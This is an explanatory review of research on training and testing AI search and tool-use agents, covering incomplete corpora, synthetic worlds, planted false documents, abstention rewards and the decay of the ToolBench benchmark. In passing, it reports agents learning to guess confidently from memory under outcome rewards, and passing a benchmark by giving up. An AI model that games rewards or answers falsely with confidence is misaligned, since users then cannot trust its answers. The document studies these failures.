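With Search-R1's outcome reward, all attempts failed on 1,624 of the 3,321 questions and all succeeded on 831, so neither group changed the weights. The other 866, about 10% of the training set, had mixed results and did change the weights. With three other training methods, between 698 and 890 questions had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues say only that the updates from mixed-result questions may largely reflect guessing. Some of the correct answers may not have been guesses, since another passage in the corpus could contain the same fact.

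### What the repaired corpus changed

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with all four methods. Unlike Search-R1's method, the other three also assign credit to individual steps or branches of a run. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged over five question sets. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

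| Method | Original corpus in training and test | Original in training, repaired in test | Repaired in training and test | Gain from repairing the training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.15 | 43.69 | 49.49 | 5.80 |
| GiGPO | 36.86 | 44.11 | 47.23 | 3.12 |
| IGPO | 36.44 | 43.70 | 49.12 | 5.42 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.76 | 42.57 | 44.63 | 2.06 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the retrieval environment matters more than the training algorithm. This clearly holds when the corpus is repaired for both training and testing, which raises scores by 9 to 13 points, while the best and worst algorithms differ by less than 5. Repairing only the training corpus gains 2 to 6 points, about as much as the choice of algorithm.

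To check the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions and trained again. The training corpus then made a difference of at most 1.03 points, and the Search-R1 agent scored about 46 with either corpus. Removing the unanswerable questions recovered a little over 2 of its 5.8 points. The rest probably came from the 3,321 extra questions that the repair made usable. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

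The Search-R1 agent also gained mainly on the three datasets that supplied its training questions. Repairing the training corpus raised its score on one of these, 2WikiMultihopQA, from 60.77 to 70.55. On Bamboogle and PopQA, which supplied no training questions, its score rose only from 45.20 to 47.00 and from 42.60 to 42.80. The other methods had mixed results on these two datasets. A complete corpus clearly makes training more effective, but there is less evidence that it makes the agent generalise better.

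### Training in a synthetic world

Zhao and colleagues could not repeat their experiments on the live web because web search cost too much. *SearchGym* trains agents to search an invented world, so that the evidence they need is not missing, and then tests them on live search.

Zhang and colleagues generated a graph of about 3,600 fictional people, cities, companies and other entities, with a document for each. For every link in the graph, such as the one from a person to a home city, they wrote 15 search queries and kept the link only if at least five of them retrieved the right document. They then turned paths through the remaining links into about 41,000 questions. One question might ask for the language of the country where a certain person's home city is. The corpus contains the evidence for every answer, and the model cannot answer from memory because the entities are fictional. Generating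 the documents and questions cost about $50.

The agent trained first on simple questions, then on longer, branching ones. It could search for short extracts and then open a page in full. Zhang and colleagues also trained it for 200 steps on real questions over Wikipedia, so its training was not purely synthetic.

The comparison agents were two versions of ASearcher, another search agent trained with RL, one on a local corpus and the other on the live web. All three agents in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B and used live Google search in the test. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch contain difficult research questions. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

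| Agent | Training environment | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | local corpus | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| ASearcher | live web | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| SearchGym | synthetic world, then Wikipedia | 42.7% | 49.0% |

The SearchGym agent beat the web-trained agent on both sets, and its training avoided the cost of live search. On GAIA, though, its lead was four of 103 questions. The two agents also differed in their training questions, the order of difficulty and how they read pages. When Zhang and colleagues removed the action for opening pages, their agent's GAIA score fell to 35.9%, below that of the web-trained ASearcher. The result shows that training without live search can produce a competitive web agent, but it does not isolate the effect of the synthetic environment.

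The two versions of ASearcher come closer to a controlled comparison. The version trained on the live web scored 12.6 points higher on GAIA and 11 points lower on xbench-DeepSearch, so the two versions' averages over these benchmarks are almost equal. Zhang and colleagues used both models as released and did not establish that they differ only in their training environment.

### Training on a snapshot and testing on live search

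A snapshot of the real web keeps the variety of real pages while allowing cheap and repeatable training. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search ClueWeb22, a large web crawl, and tested it with a live search service. The test questions were also new to the agent, which had trained only on synthetic questions written from ClueWeb22 pages.

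They first fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on about 6,300 successful runs by an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, then trained them with RL. Their main concern was efficiency, so when all attempts at a question had the same result, they returned the question to the pool to retry after the policy had changed.

| Stage | Qwen3-1.7B, live search | Qwen3-4B, live search |
|---|---|---|
| No agent training | 43.9% | 59.8% |
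| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.2% | 64.1% |
| After RL on the snapshot | 66.0% | 71.3% |

These scores are averages over seven question sets. Within each column, the model, tools and test stay the same, so the last two rows show that RL on a frozen snapshot improved performance on the live web by 10.8 points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger one.

Coelho and colleagues report no version trained on the live web, so we don't know whether live training would have worked better. They also report no score for the trained agent on the snapshot, so we don't know how much performance it lost in moving to the live web.

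### Training on the live web

Zheng and colleagues make the strongest case for training on the live web, calling it "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. Their agent, DeepResearcher, receives ten search results at a time and chooses which pages to open. A second agent reads each chosen page in segments, stops if the opening looks irrelevant, and returns only the useful parts. The reward is −1 for a badly formatted response and otherwise an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

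DeepResearcher reports gains of up to 28.9 points over prompted agents and up to 7.2 over agents trained with RL on local corpora. Besides training on the live web, it differed from the locally trained agents in its reading agent, reward and mix of training questions. Any of these could account for part of the 7.2 points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of live training.

Later results suggest that live training may not be necessary. On seven question sets, Coelho and colleagues report a score of 61.8% for DeepResearcher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the live web, and 66.0% for their own 1.7-billion-parameter agent, trained on a snapshot. The two agents also differ in environment, base model and training data. The base model alone can matter a great deal, since the newer Qwen3-4B scored 59.8% with no agent training.

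The missing experiment is to train two copies of the same model with the same questions, tools and reward, one on a snapshot and the other on the live web, and then test each copy in both settings.

### Searching a much larger collection

The live web is also far larger than a typical training corpus. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fixed collections of up to 553 million documents. Its harness, also called CORE, finds relevant passages, gives the agent only the best short extract from each, and lets the agent ask for more of the surrounding text. The harness requires no further training of the model. Of the three models tested, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B is a trained research agent and the other two are general-purpose models.

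| Documents in the collection | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand web pages | 830 | 94.9% | 80.1% | 87.1% |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 232 | 51.3% | 28.5% | 34.1% |
| 553 million web documents | 57 | 68.4% | 45.6% | 35.1% |

All three models did much worse on the two large collections than on the small one, but their scores did not fall steadily with size. GPT-5.4 scored 17 points higher on 553 million documents than on 6 million. Each collection has its own questions, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The largest collection also has only 57 questions, so the 95% margin of error on GPT-5.4's score there is about 12 points either way.

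The way the questions were chosen may have made the largest collection easier. The collection uses only the BrowseComp-Plus questions for which a pipeline of agents and human reviewers could find all the evidence in the new documents. Many of the documents also repeat the same facts, so an agent has several chances to find each one. GPT-5.4 answered 68% of the questions correctly but retrieved, on average, only 20% of the relevant documents per question.

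Some scores are also higher because models can answer questions from memory. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 questions over the same 553 million documents. It answered 85.0% correctly with search and 52.5% without tools. For the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, the figures were 16.3% and 5.0%.

*Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) tests the effect of collection size alone by keeping 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions fixed and adding 900,000 distracting pages to the original 100,000. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents that search files with terminal commands have trouble as the collection grows.

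Larger collections may also require more searching than an agent did in training. GPT-5.4 averaged 17 searches per question on the smallest collection and 42 on Wikipedia. When Zhao and colleagues trained an agent with a limit of four searches and tested it with a limit of 32, its score stayed at 49.49, but their questions rarely needed long searches. Lowering the limit had a larger effect, as an agent trained with a limit of eight scored 44.29 under that limit and 20.97 when the test allowed only four.

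### Facts that change after training

Like documents, reference answers go out of date. Search-R1's training data includes a question about the rank of India's economy by nominal GDP, with the reference answer "seventh", but Zhang and colleagues give the current answer as "fourth". If a developer trained on the live web but kept the old reference answer, an agent that found the current rank would get no reward, while one that remembered the old rank would get the full reward. Training would then favour memory over search, much as it does when a document is missing.

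Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check Search-R1's training data for such problems. The model marked 12.75% of the questions as time-sensitive and 20.64% as defective in some way. These figures are approximate because the model can be wrong or out of date.

Benchmark answers can also go out of date. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, keeps the wording of each question fixed and refreshes the reference answer from professional data. To pass, an agent therefore has to find the current value rather than repeat an answer that used to be correct. The web pages it searches may mix old and new figures, different reporting periods and different definitions of the same measure.

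Refreshing a benchmark's answers does not help much if the model already knows most of them. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested models without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of the questions in the latest version of FreshQA, an older benchmark whose annotators update the answers regularly, but 20.5% of LiveNewsBench's own questions about recent news. A high FreshQA score is thus weak evidence that an agent can search. The lower score on LiveNewsBench shows that memory is not enough for the newer questions, but it does not measure how well any agent answers them with search.

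*BlindToChange* (2026) reports that agents fail to search for relevant changes when the request does not mention them. For example, if a funder changed its eligibility rules last month, an agent asked only to write a grant application might never look for the new rules, even though it might find them if asked directly about recent changes.

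## Lowering the quality of the documents

On the live web, a search can return pages that are off topic, false or from a disreputable site. When an agent's score falls there, it is hard to tell which of these faults is the cause. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) introduces the faults one at a time. It replaces the search engine with a language model that writes one new document for each query. Each document is about 100 words long and has a title and a web address.

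### How the degraded documents are made

*DeepStress* controls the trustworthiness, relevance and factuality of each document. Trustworthiness is whether the source looks credible. For an untrustworthy document, the simulator takes a domain from a public list of misleading and fake websites and instructs the writing model, Gemma-4-31B, to produce sensational clickbait, but the facts stay correct. Relevance is whether the document addresses the query. For an irrelevant document, the simulator picks an unrelated question from the same dataset and writes an accurate document about that question. Factuality is whether the claims are true. The simulator bases correct documents on the evidence supplied with the dataset, and instructs the model to introduce severe errors when it needs a false one.

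For a query about Debussy's use of orchestral colour, the untrustworthy document begins "OMG you won't believe" but correctly credits him with musical impressionism. The irrelevant document is about a siege of Sparta in 272 BC. The false document describes Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer who refused to use orchestral colour.

For each property, 100%, 50% or 0% of the documents are good. Rousseau and colleagues lower one property at a time and keep the other two at 100%, which gives seven conditions, including the one with all three at 100%. Three annotators checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgements matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factuality. Most of the factuality mismatches were documents meant to be correct that an annotator judged false, so even the best condition contains some errors.

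The test used 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, and allowed up to 100 searches per question. The twelve systems included GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and several smaller agents trained with RL. These smaller agents included Search-R1, DR Tulu and SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter agent that Rousseau and colleagues had trained to search scientific papers.

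A separate model, GPT-4.1, classified each final answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, meaning that the agent said it did not know or lacked information. Rousseau and colleagues separately counted the cases where the agent ran out of searches and those where it stopped without a properly marked answer. The table combines these two outcomes as "no answer".

| System | Documents | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | No answer |
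|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | all good | 80.2% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | untrustworthy | 79.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | irrelevant | 14.5% | 79.2% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| | false | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DR Tulu | all good | 59.8% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| | untrustworthy | 40.9% | 20.5% | 0.3% | 38.4% |
| | irrelevant | 11.6% | 33.8% | 3.5% | 51.0% |
| | false | 11.1% | 59.1% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
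| GPT-5-mini, low effort | all good | 71.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| | untrustworthy | 62.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| | irrelevant | 31.2% | 24.8% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| | false | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | all good | 63.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 32.0% |
| | untrustworthy | 33.0% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 62.7% |
| | irrelevant | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 70.0% |
| | false | 24.2% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 63.5% |

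### How the agents fail

Search-R1 almost always gives an answer, and it never abstained when given irrelevant or false documents. Irrelevant documents raised its share of incorrect answers from 19.5% to 79.2%, and false documents raised it to 89.5%.

GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers. At low effort it abstained on almost half the questions when the documents were irrelevant or false. At high effort it mostly kept searching until it reached the limit, which avoids a wrong answer but uses 100 searches. It also reached the limit on 32% of questions when every document was good, so bad evidence only partly explains this behaviour.

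DR Tulu gave fewer incorrect answers when the sources were untrustworthy, but it hardly ever abstained. Most of the extra runs without an answer ended without the marker that closes an answer, which is a formatting failure. Rousseau and colleagues also ran the same weights with the reasoning suppressed. With irrelevant documents, that version gave 73.9% incorrect answers, compared with 33.8% for the normal version, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 12%. The harness therefore had a large effect on how the agent failed.

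False documents seem harder to detect than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR abstained on 38.0% of questions when the documents were irrelevant but on only 15.2% when they were false.

Some correct answers came from memory. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 65.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any search tool, and still answered 60% correctly when every document was false. Search-R1 answered 32% correctly from memory, but at most 21% with false documents, even assuming that all its correct answers were on HotpotQA. The false documents therefore apparently caused it to miss some questions it could have answered from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, where memory is little help, average accuracy across all systems fell to 0.3%.

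The condition with only good documents is much easier than real search. Search-R1 scored 80.2% over both sets, which implies at least 60% on BrowseComp-Plus. Its larger 32-billion-parameter version scored about 10% there with a real retriever. The simulator writes documents from the annotated evidence, so the agent does not have to find that evidence itself. The scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting performance on the web.

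### Why a steady score can be a bad sign

Search-R1 scored 80.2%, 78.2% and 79.0% as the share of trustworthy sources fell from 100% to 50% to 0%. The margin of error is about four points, so these scores are effectively equal. They do not establish that the agent is robust to low-quality documents, because the untrustworthy documents were still factually correct, and an agent that ignores the source would lose no accuracy by believing them.

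Suppose an agent is asked where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born, and its only search result for the singer's name is a gossip page on a known fake-news site. If the page names Britney Spears, an agent that accepts whatever it retrieves looks up her birthplace and answers correctly. If the page names Beyoncé instead, the agent follows the same procedure and answers Houston, which is wrong. A more careful agent would look for a second source and might abstain if it found none. Abstaining would lower its score in the first case but avoid the error in the second.

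Which policy is better depends on how often such pages are right and how much a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, and disreputable pages are right with probability $c$, accepting them beats abstaining when

$$c-(1-c)L>0, \quad\text{or}\quad c>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If the penalty for an error is four times the reward for a correct answer, accepting what the pages say is worthwhile only if they are right more than 80% of the time. In the untrustworthy condition of *DeepStress*, they were right nearly all the time, so accepting them was the best policy. Rousseau and colleagues did not test false content from untrustworthy sources, but Search-R1's 89.5% error rate with false documents from credible-looking sources suggests that it would do badly there too.

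Search-R1's sampled reasoning steps almost never included concerns about document quality, which is further evidence that it does not take credibility into account. By contrast, GPT-5 systems and DR Tulu more often included a particular source or website in their queries when the results looked untrustworthy. Search-R1's training corpus contained only Wikipedia, so its reward never depended on distinguishing good sources from bad ones.

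Rousseau and colleagues propose a score that gives credit for caution. They multiply the shares of trustworthy, relevant and factual documents that the agent received to get a reliability $\rho$. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention or an exhausted search budget scores $1-\rho$, and anything else scores 0. When no source is trustworthy, $\rho$ is 0 and abstaining earns full credit. In the untrustworthy condition, GPT-5-mini at high effort scores about 0.96 and Search-R1 scores 0.79, although Search-R1 gave more than twice as many correct answers. An agent that always abstained would score 1 in this condition. The ranking therefore depends on a prior judgement that an agent should be free to reject a disreputable source even when the source is right.

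### When documents contradict each other

In the 50% factuality condition, each document has an even chance of being false. The correct documents share the same evidence, while the false ones may disagree, so an agent can look for the claim that recurs. An agent that searches for the same fact five times would get at least two correct documents 81% of the time.

An agent that relied on one document per question would score halfway between its results with all-true and all-false documents. Search-R1 scored 51%, compared with a midpoint of 45%. GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 68%, compared with a midpoint of 56%, which suggests more cross-checking. This comparison is rough because many of the questions require several facts.

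Looking for agreement among documents works less well when false claims are repeated. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting passages. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference.

A single plausible false document can also sharply reduce accuracy. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built invented worlds with 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It could still search for and read the truthful articles, but the tested models rarely searched much more and remained confident in their wrong answers.

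*DRNOISE* (2026) used 100 tasks in which the agent must assemble the answer from several records. In one, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records support the correct answer, but no single document gives it. The noisy version adds one ordinary-looking document that directly names the wrong supplier.

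| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task with the false document present, down from 7.1 without it. When it received all the records at once, along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. So it could usually resolve the conflict, but when searching, it often stopped before it had gathered the evidence. Instructing it to verify what it found raised its accuracy only from 12% to 28%.

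The design favours the false answer because the agent can copy it but has to work out the true one. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63% when a document that directly stated the correct answer replaced one set of records.

*DRNOISE* also varied the apparent source of the false claim. When the claim came from a trade publication, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had previously solved. The figure was 82.7% for an official audit report and 54.3% for a hedged, anonymous forum post. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, and that the passage's writing style made little difference.

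Like *DeepStress*, these tests show that agents often accept false claims and give too little weight to credibility. The results for large general-purpose models differ, however. GPT-5-mini gave few wrong answers in *DeepStress*, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 were easily misled in the other two tests. Much of this difference may be due to the kind of falsehood used, since a model can draw on what it already knows to reject the claim that Debussy was a Baroque composer, but has no prior knowledge of an invented supplier.

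True documents can still mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true evidence that answered a slightly different question, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. On one benchmark, the trained research agent Tongyi DeepResearch lost 17.3 points, while the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3. In a sample of 100 questions, Tongyi opened at least one of the added documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Such documents are probably harder to recognise as irrelevant than documents on an unrelated topic.

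Misinformation may be uncommon in ordinary search results. Annotators for *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) found it in only 5 of 458 sets of real results, although 65% of the sets contained some conflict or difference between sources. Researchers therefore need artificial tests to study the effect of false documents, but the error rates in these tests do not estimate how often an agent would fail in everyday use.

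### Whether narrow rewards are to blame

Rousseau and colleagues conclude that narrow RL rewards tend to make agents brittle, while the scale and diversity of GPT training make them more robust. A plausible mechanism for the brittleness is that Search-R1's outcome reward favours guessing over abstaining, including when documents are missing during training.

However, the systems also differ in size, base model, training data and harness, and OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models. Rousseau and colleagues' results for untrained Qwen2.5 models allow a closer comparison. In the table, "degraded" is the average over the three conditions in which one property is at 0%, and the last column is their score with credit for caution.

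| Model | Correct, good documents | Correct, degraded documents | Score with credit for caution, degraded documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60% | 22% | 0.44 |
| SpiqaDR, trained from that model | 61% | 24% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 80% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68% | 36% | 0.66 |

Training barely changed SpiqaDR's results, so there is no sign that it made the model more brittle. Search-R1 answered more questions correctly than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in both conditions, but its score with credit for caution was slightly lower. That fits the proposed explanation, although the difference is small and the two models may not have started from the same weights. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model did much better on this score than either 7-billion-parameter model, so size could explain part of GPT-5-mini's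 advantage. DR Tulu also fits the explanation poorly, because it almost never abstained even though its developers trained it with detailed, changing grading criteria, a much broader reward than Search-R1's.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same questions, with the same search engine and harness, and change only the reward. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *BAPO*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions. One was rewarded only for correct answers. The other could also earn 0.5 for answering "I don't know" when none of its attempts at a question was correct, though the method sometimes withheld this reward to keep the agent from giving up too early.

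Across four question sets, the correctness-only agent answered an average of 51.7% of all questions correctly and never abstained. The agent that sometimes abstained averaged 50.5% on all questions and 57.8% on those it answered. The correctness-only agent failed on about 77% of the questions the other agent abstained from, so most abstentions lost no correct answer relative to the correctness-only agent.

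Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a similar effect with the same base model. Their reward for abstaining is larger for questions that an earlier version of the agent usually got wrong. If that version succeeded with probability $p$, the basic reward is $1-p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ controls how strongly training encourages an attempt. With $\gamma=0.2$, abstaining earns about 0.13 on a question with a 50% chance of success and 0.45 on one with a 5% chance. The method also lowers the reward when the agent abstains too often. Abstentions rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. Accuracy on the questions the agent answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

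When the model was trained without first being fine-tuned on successful runs, a simpler, fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. This probably happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Early in training, when most attempts fail, even a tiny reward can therefore push the model strongly towards abstaining.

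These two studies show that the reward affects whether an agent abstains, but both tested their agents with ordinary Wikipedia search. An agent that has learned to abstain when it finds nothing useful may still accept a confidently worded false document. Running both of Liu and colleagues' agents on *DeepStress* would test the explanation directly, especially in a condition where the untrustworthy sources are also wrong.

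## Real tools that are new, altered or gone

In the search experiments, the agent usually kept the same tool but got different documents back. Many agents also depend on web APIs (functions that a program can call over the internet), which companies regularly add, change and withdraw. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to use thousands of real APIs and tested it on others absent from its training. Its dataset, ToolBench, became a well-known test of tool use, but ToolBench scores soon became hard to reproduce, partly because the APIs behind it stopped working.

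### How ToolBench tested new tools

Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers publish APIs. A tool is a bundle of related APIs, such as one that reads from a database and one that writes to it. After discarding APIs that failed, responded slowly or returned error pages, they kept 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, less than a third of what they had collected.

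ChatGPT wrote requests for sampled groups of these APIs and then tried to fulfil them with real calls. Qin and colleagues used a tree search, which lets the model abandon a failing line of calls and go back to try another, whereas a *ReAct* agent follows a single line to the end. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 126,486 successful runs and called the result ToolLLaMA.

The test had three levels of novelty. Suppose the training tools include a weather forecaster but nothing about sport:

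- **New requests for known tools.** The user asks the same forecaster about another city. An agent that has memorised how to call the forecaster can pass.
- **New tools in a known category.** The agent has to use a rival weather service, with other function names and parameters. It must read the new documentation, but the subject and the typical requests are familiar.
- **New tools in a new category.** The agent has to look up football results, so the subject is unfamiliar as well.

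At every level, the tools came from the same marketplace, and the agent received their documentation and wrote its calls in the same format as in training. The documentation was meant to match the tools, so the levels test whether an agent can use a new tool from its documentation, but not whether it can cope when a tool no longer matches its description.

### What the original scores showed

With tree search, ToolLLaMA passed 57.0% of single-tool requests for known tools, 61.0% for new tools in known categories and 62.0% for tools in new categories. On requests that needed several tools from one category, it passed 77.0% whether or not the category was new. Qin and colleagues concluded that ToolLLaMA generalises robustly to unseen APIs and needs only their documentation to adapt.

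Each level had its own requests, so the slight rise with novelty does not show that new tools were easier for the agent. ChatGPT, which had no ToolBench training, scored 54.5%, 65.0% and 60.5% on the same three single-tool sets. ToolLLaMA scored 2.5 points higher than ChatGPT on the first set, 4 points lower on the second and 1.5 points higher on the third. Each set had 200 requests, which gives a single score a margin of error of about seven points, and these differences show no clear loss of performance from novelty.

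Two features of the test made it easier than real use. First, the agent received the APIs from which ChatGPT had written the request, so it did not have to find them among 16,464. The average pass rate was about the same when a separately trained retriever supplied five APIs instead (67.3%, compared with 66.7%). Second, the pass rate counted some failures as successes. If ChatGPT, which also acted as the judge, considered a request unsolvable, the agent could pass by giving up. The agent could also pass on a solvable request if it had tried all the APIs and got nothing useful.

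### How the test decayed

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran the test on single-tool requests for known tools. ToolLLaMA's pass rate with tree search fell from 57.0% to 34.0%, although the model had not changed. ChatGPT's fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%.

Guo and colleagues tested how many of the APIs still worked by having GPT-4 Turbo write calls to them and sorting the responses by keyword.

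| Result of the call | APIs | Share of all APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Error in the benchmark's own processing | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Parameter error | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

Only 44.4% of the APIs worked. The largest group of failures came from mistakes in how the benchmark had processed the API documentation, which Guo and colleagues then corrected. About 22% of the APIs could not be reached, could not be found or rejected the parameters. This figure may overstate how many APIs had changed or disappeared, because some connection errors may have been temporary timeouts and GPT-4 Turbo may have written some of the calls badly.

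The judge was also unstable. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests three times with a single line of calls and three times with tree search. The judge labelled an average of 31 requests unsolvable after the single-line runs and 60 after the tree searches. It counted about the same number of answers that solved the request, 18 and 20, yet the average pass rate was 34% for the single line and 51% for tree search. Most of that difference came from the judge's inconsistent labels of which requests were solvable.

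When APIs in a live benchmark stop working, scores can therefore rise or fall. A dead API makes a request harder to fulfil, but it can also let an agent pass more easily by giving up. The fall from 57.0% to 34.0% shows that the benchmark was no longer measuring the same thing, but it does not show how much dead tools reduced ToolLLaMA's performance.

### A cache and a simulator in place of live services

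Guo and colleagues repaired the benchmark by placing a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. The server first looks for each call in a cache of about 165,000 stored replies. If it finds no match, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a reply from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples. The server saves each new reply for later runs.

Three language models judged which of the original 1,100 requests were solvable, and the 765 that remained became the fixed set. GPT-4 Turbo replaced ChatGPT as the judge of the answers.

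The next table compares results from the original and repaired tests on single-tool requests, all using tree search. In the repaired test, ChatGPT is a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

| Level of novelty | ToolLLaMA, original | ChatGPT, original | ToolLLaMA, repaired | ChatGPT, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New requests, known tools | 57.0% | 54.5% | 44.5% | 60.3% |
| New tools, known category | 61.0% | 65.0% | 48.9% | 67.1% |
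| New tools, new category | 62.0% | 60.5% | 49.6% | 66.2% |

On the repaired test, ToolLLaMA is 16 to 18 points behind ChatGPT, which contradicts the claim that a small trained model had caught up with its teacher. The gap is about the same at every level, so the more limited finding still stands that ToolLLaMA did about as well with new, documented tools as with those it had trained on.

The virtual server makes the tools stable. When Guo and colleagues disabled half the working tools, GPT-4's score with tree search went from 69.7% to 69.9%. Agents' scores fell considerably during similar outages without the server. Human annotators had trouble telling simulated replies from real ones, and an evaluator judged that 90% of 50 sampled simulated replies reasonably followed the documentation.

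However, a test that hides outages cannot measure how well an agent handles them. The simulator's instructions tell it to leave the error field empty and always return useful content, even if the stored examples are mostly error messages. An agent may therefore get a plausible reply to a faulty call that the real service would have rejected. The cache contains some genuine errors, but the simulated part of the environment returns fewer errors than real services would.

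The replies also need not be true. Guo and colleagues accept a made-up temperature in reply to a weather request, as long as it is reasonable. Such replies can test whether an agent calls the right function, but not whether it notices a wrong value or resolves a conflict between two services.

Replacing the APIs with a language model also makes the benchmark depend on another live service. GPT-4's average score with tree search fell from 69.7% in February 2024 to 58.5% in May, when a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Guo and colleagues did not isolate the judge's effect, so other changes may have contributed. The earlier judge matched human labels on whether an answer solved the request only 74% of the time. A fixed cache and a program that checks the result would be more stable, but they would cover fewer tools and fewer ways of solving a task.

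### Training agents on altered tools

ToolBench gave the agent documentation for each new tool. In practice, the documentation in an agent's prompt can be out of date and describe a function that the server has since renamed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* and proposed a training method for it, ToolEVO.

ToolQA-D, the benchmark built for ToolEVO, contains questions about seven collections of data, including flights, coffee prices and Yelp reviews. GPT-4 randomly altered the names, parameters and reply formats of the APIs used to answer them, producing two altered sets. The agent's prompt always described the original APIs, so the agent could learn of a change only from the server's replies. ToolEVO used one altered set for training (the in-pattern changes) and kept the other for testing (the out-of-pattern changes).

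In training, the model explores a tree of possible API calls using Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have led to correct answers but also tries less explored ones. If a call returns an error, the model reasons about the cause and tries again. Once it has successfully called a changed API, it can add a new description of that API to its prompt. Chen and colleagues collected about 30,000 runs this way and fine-tuned the model on the successful ones, including their errors and recoveries.

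For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on runs that the same search collected with unaltered APIs. The table gives average accuracy on the easier questions.

| Model | Original APIs | In-pattern changes | Out-of-pattern changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no agent training | 35.5% | 31.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama3-8B, trained on original APIs | 70.2% | 37.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
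| Qwen2-7B, no agent training | 48.2% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on original APIs | 68.8% | 40.8% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7% | 68.7% | 65.3% |

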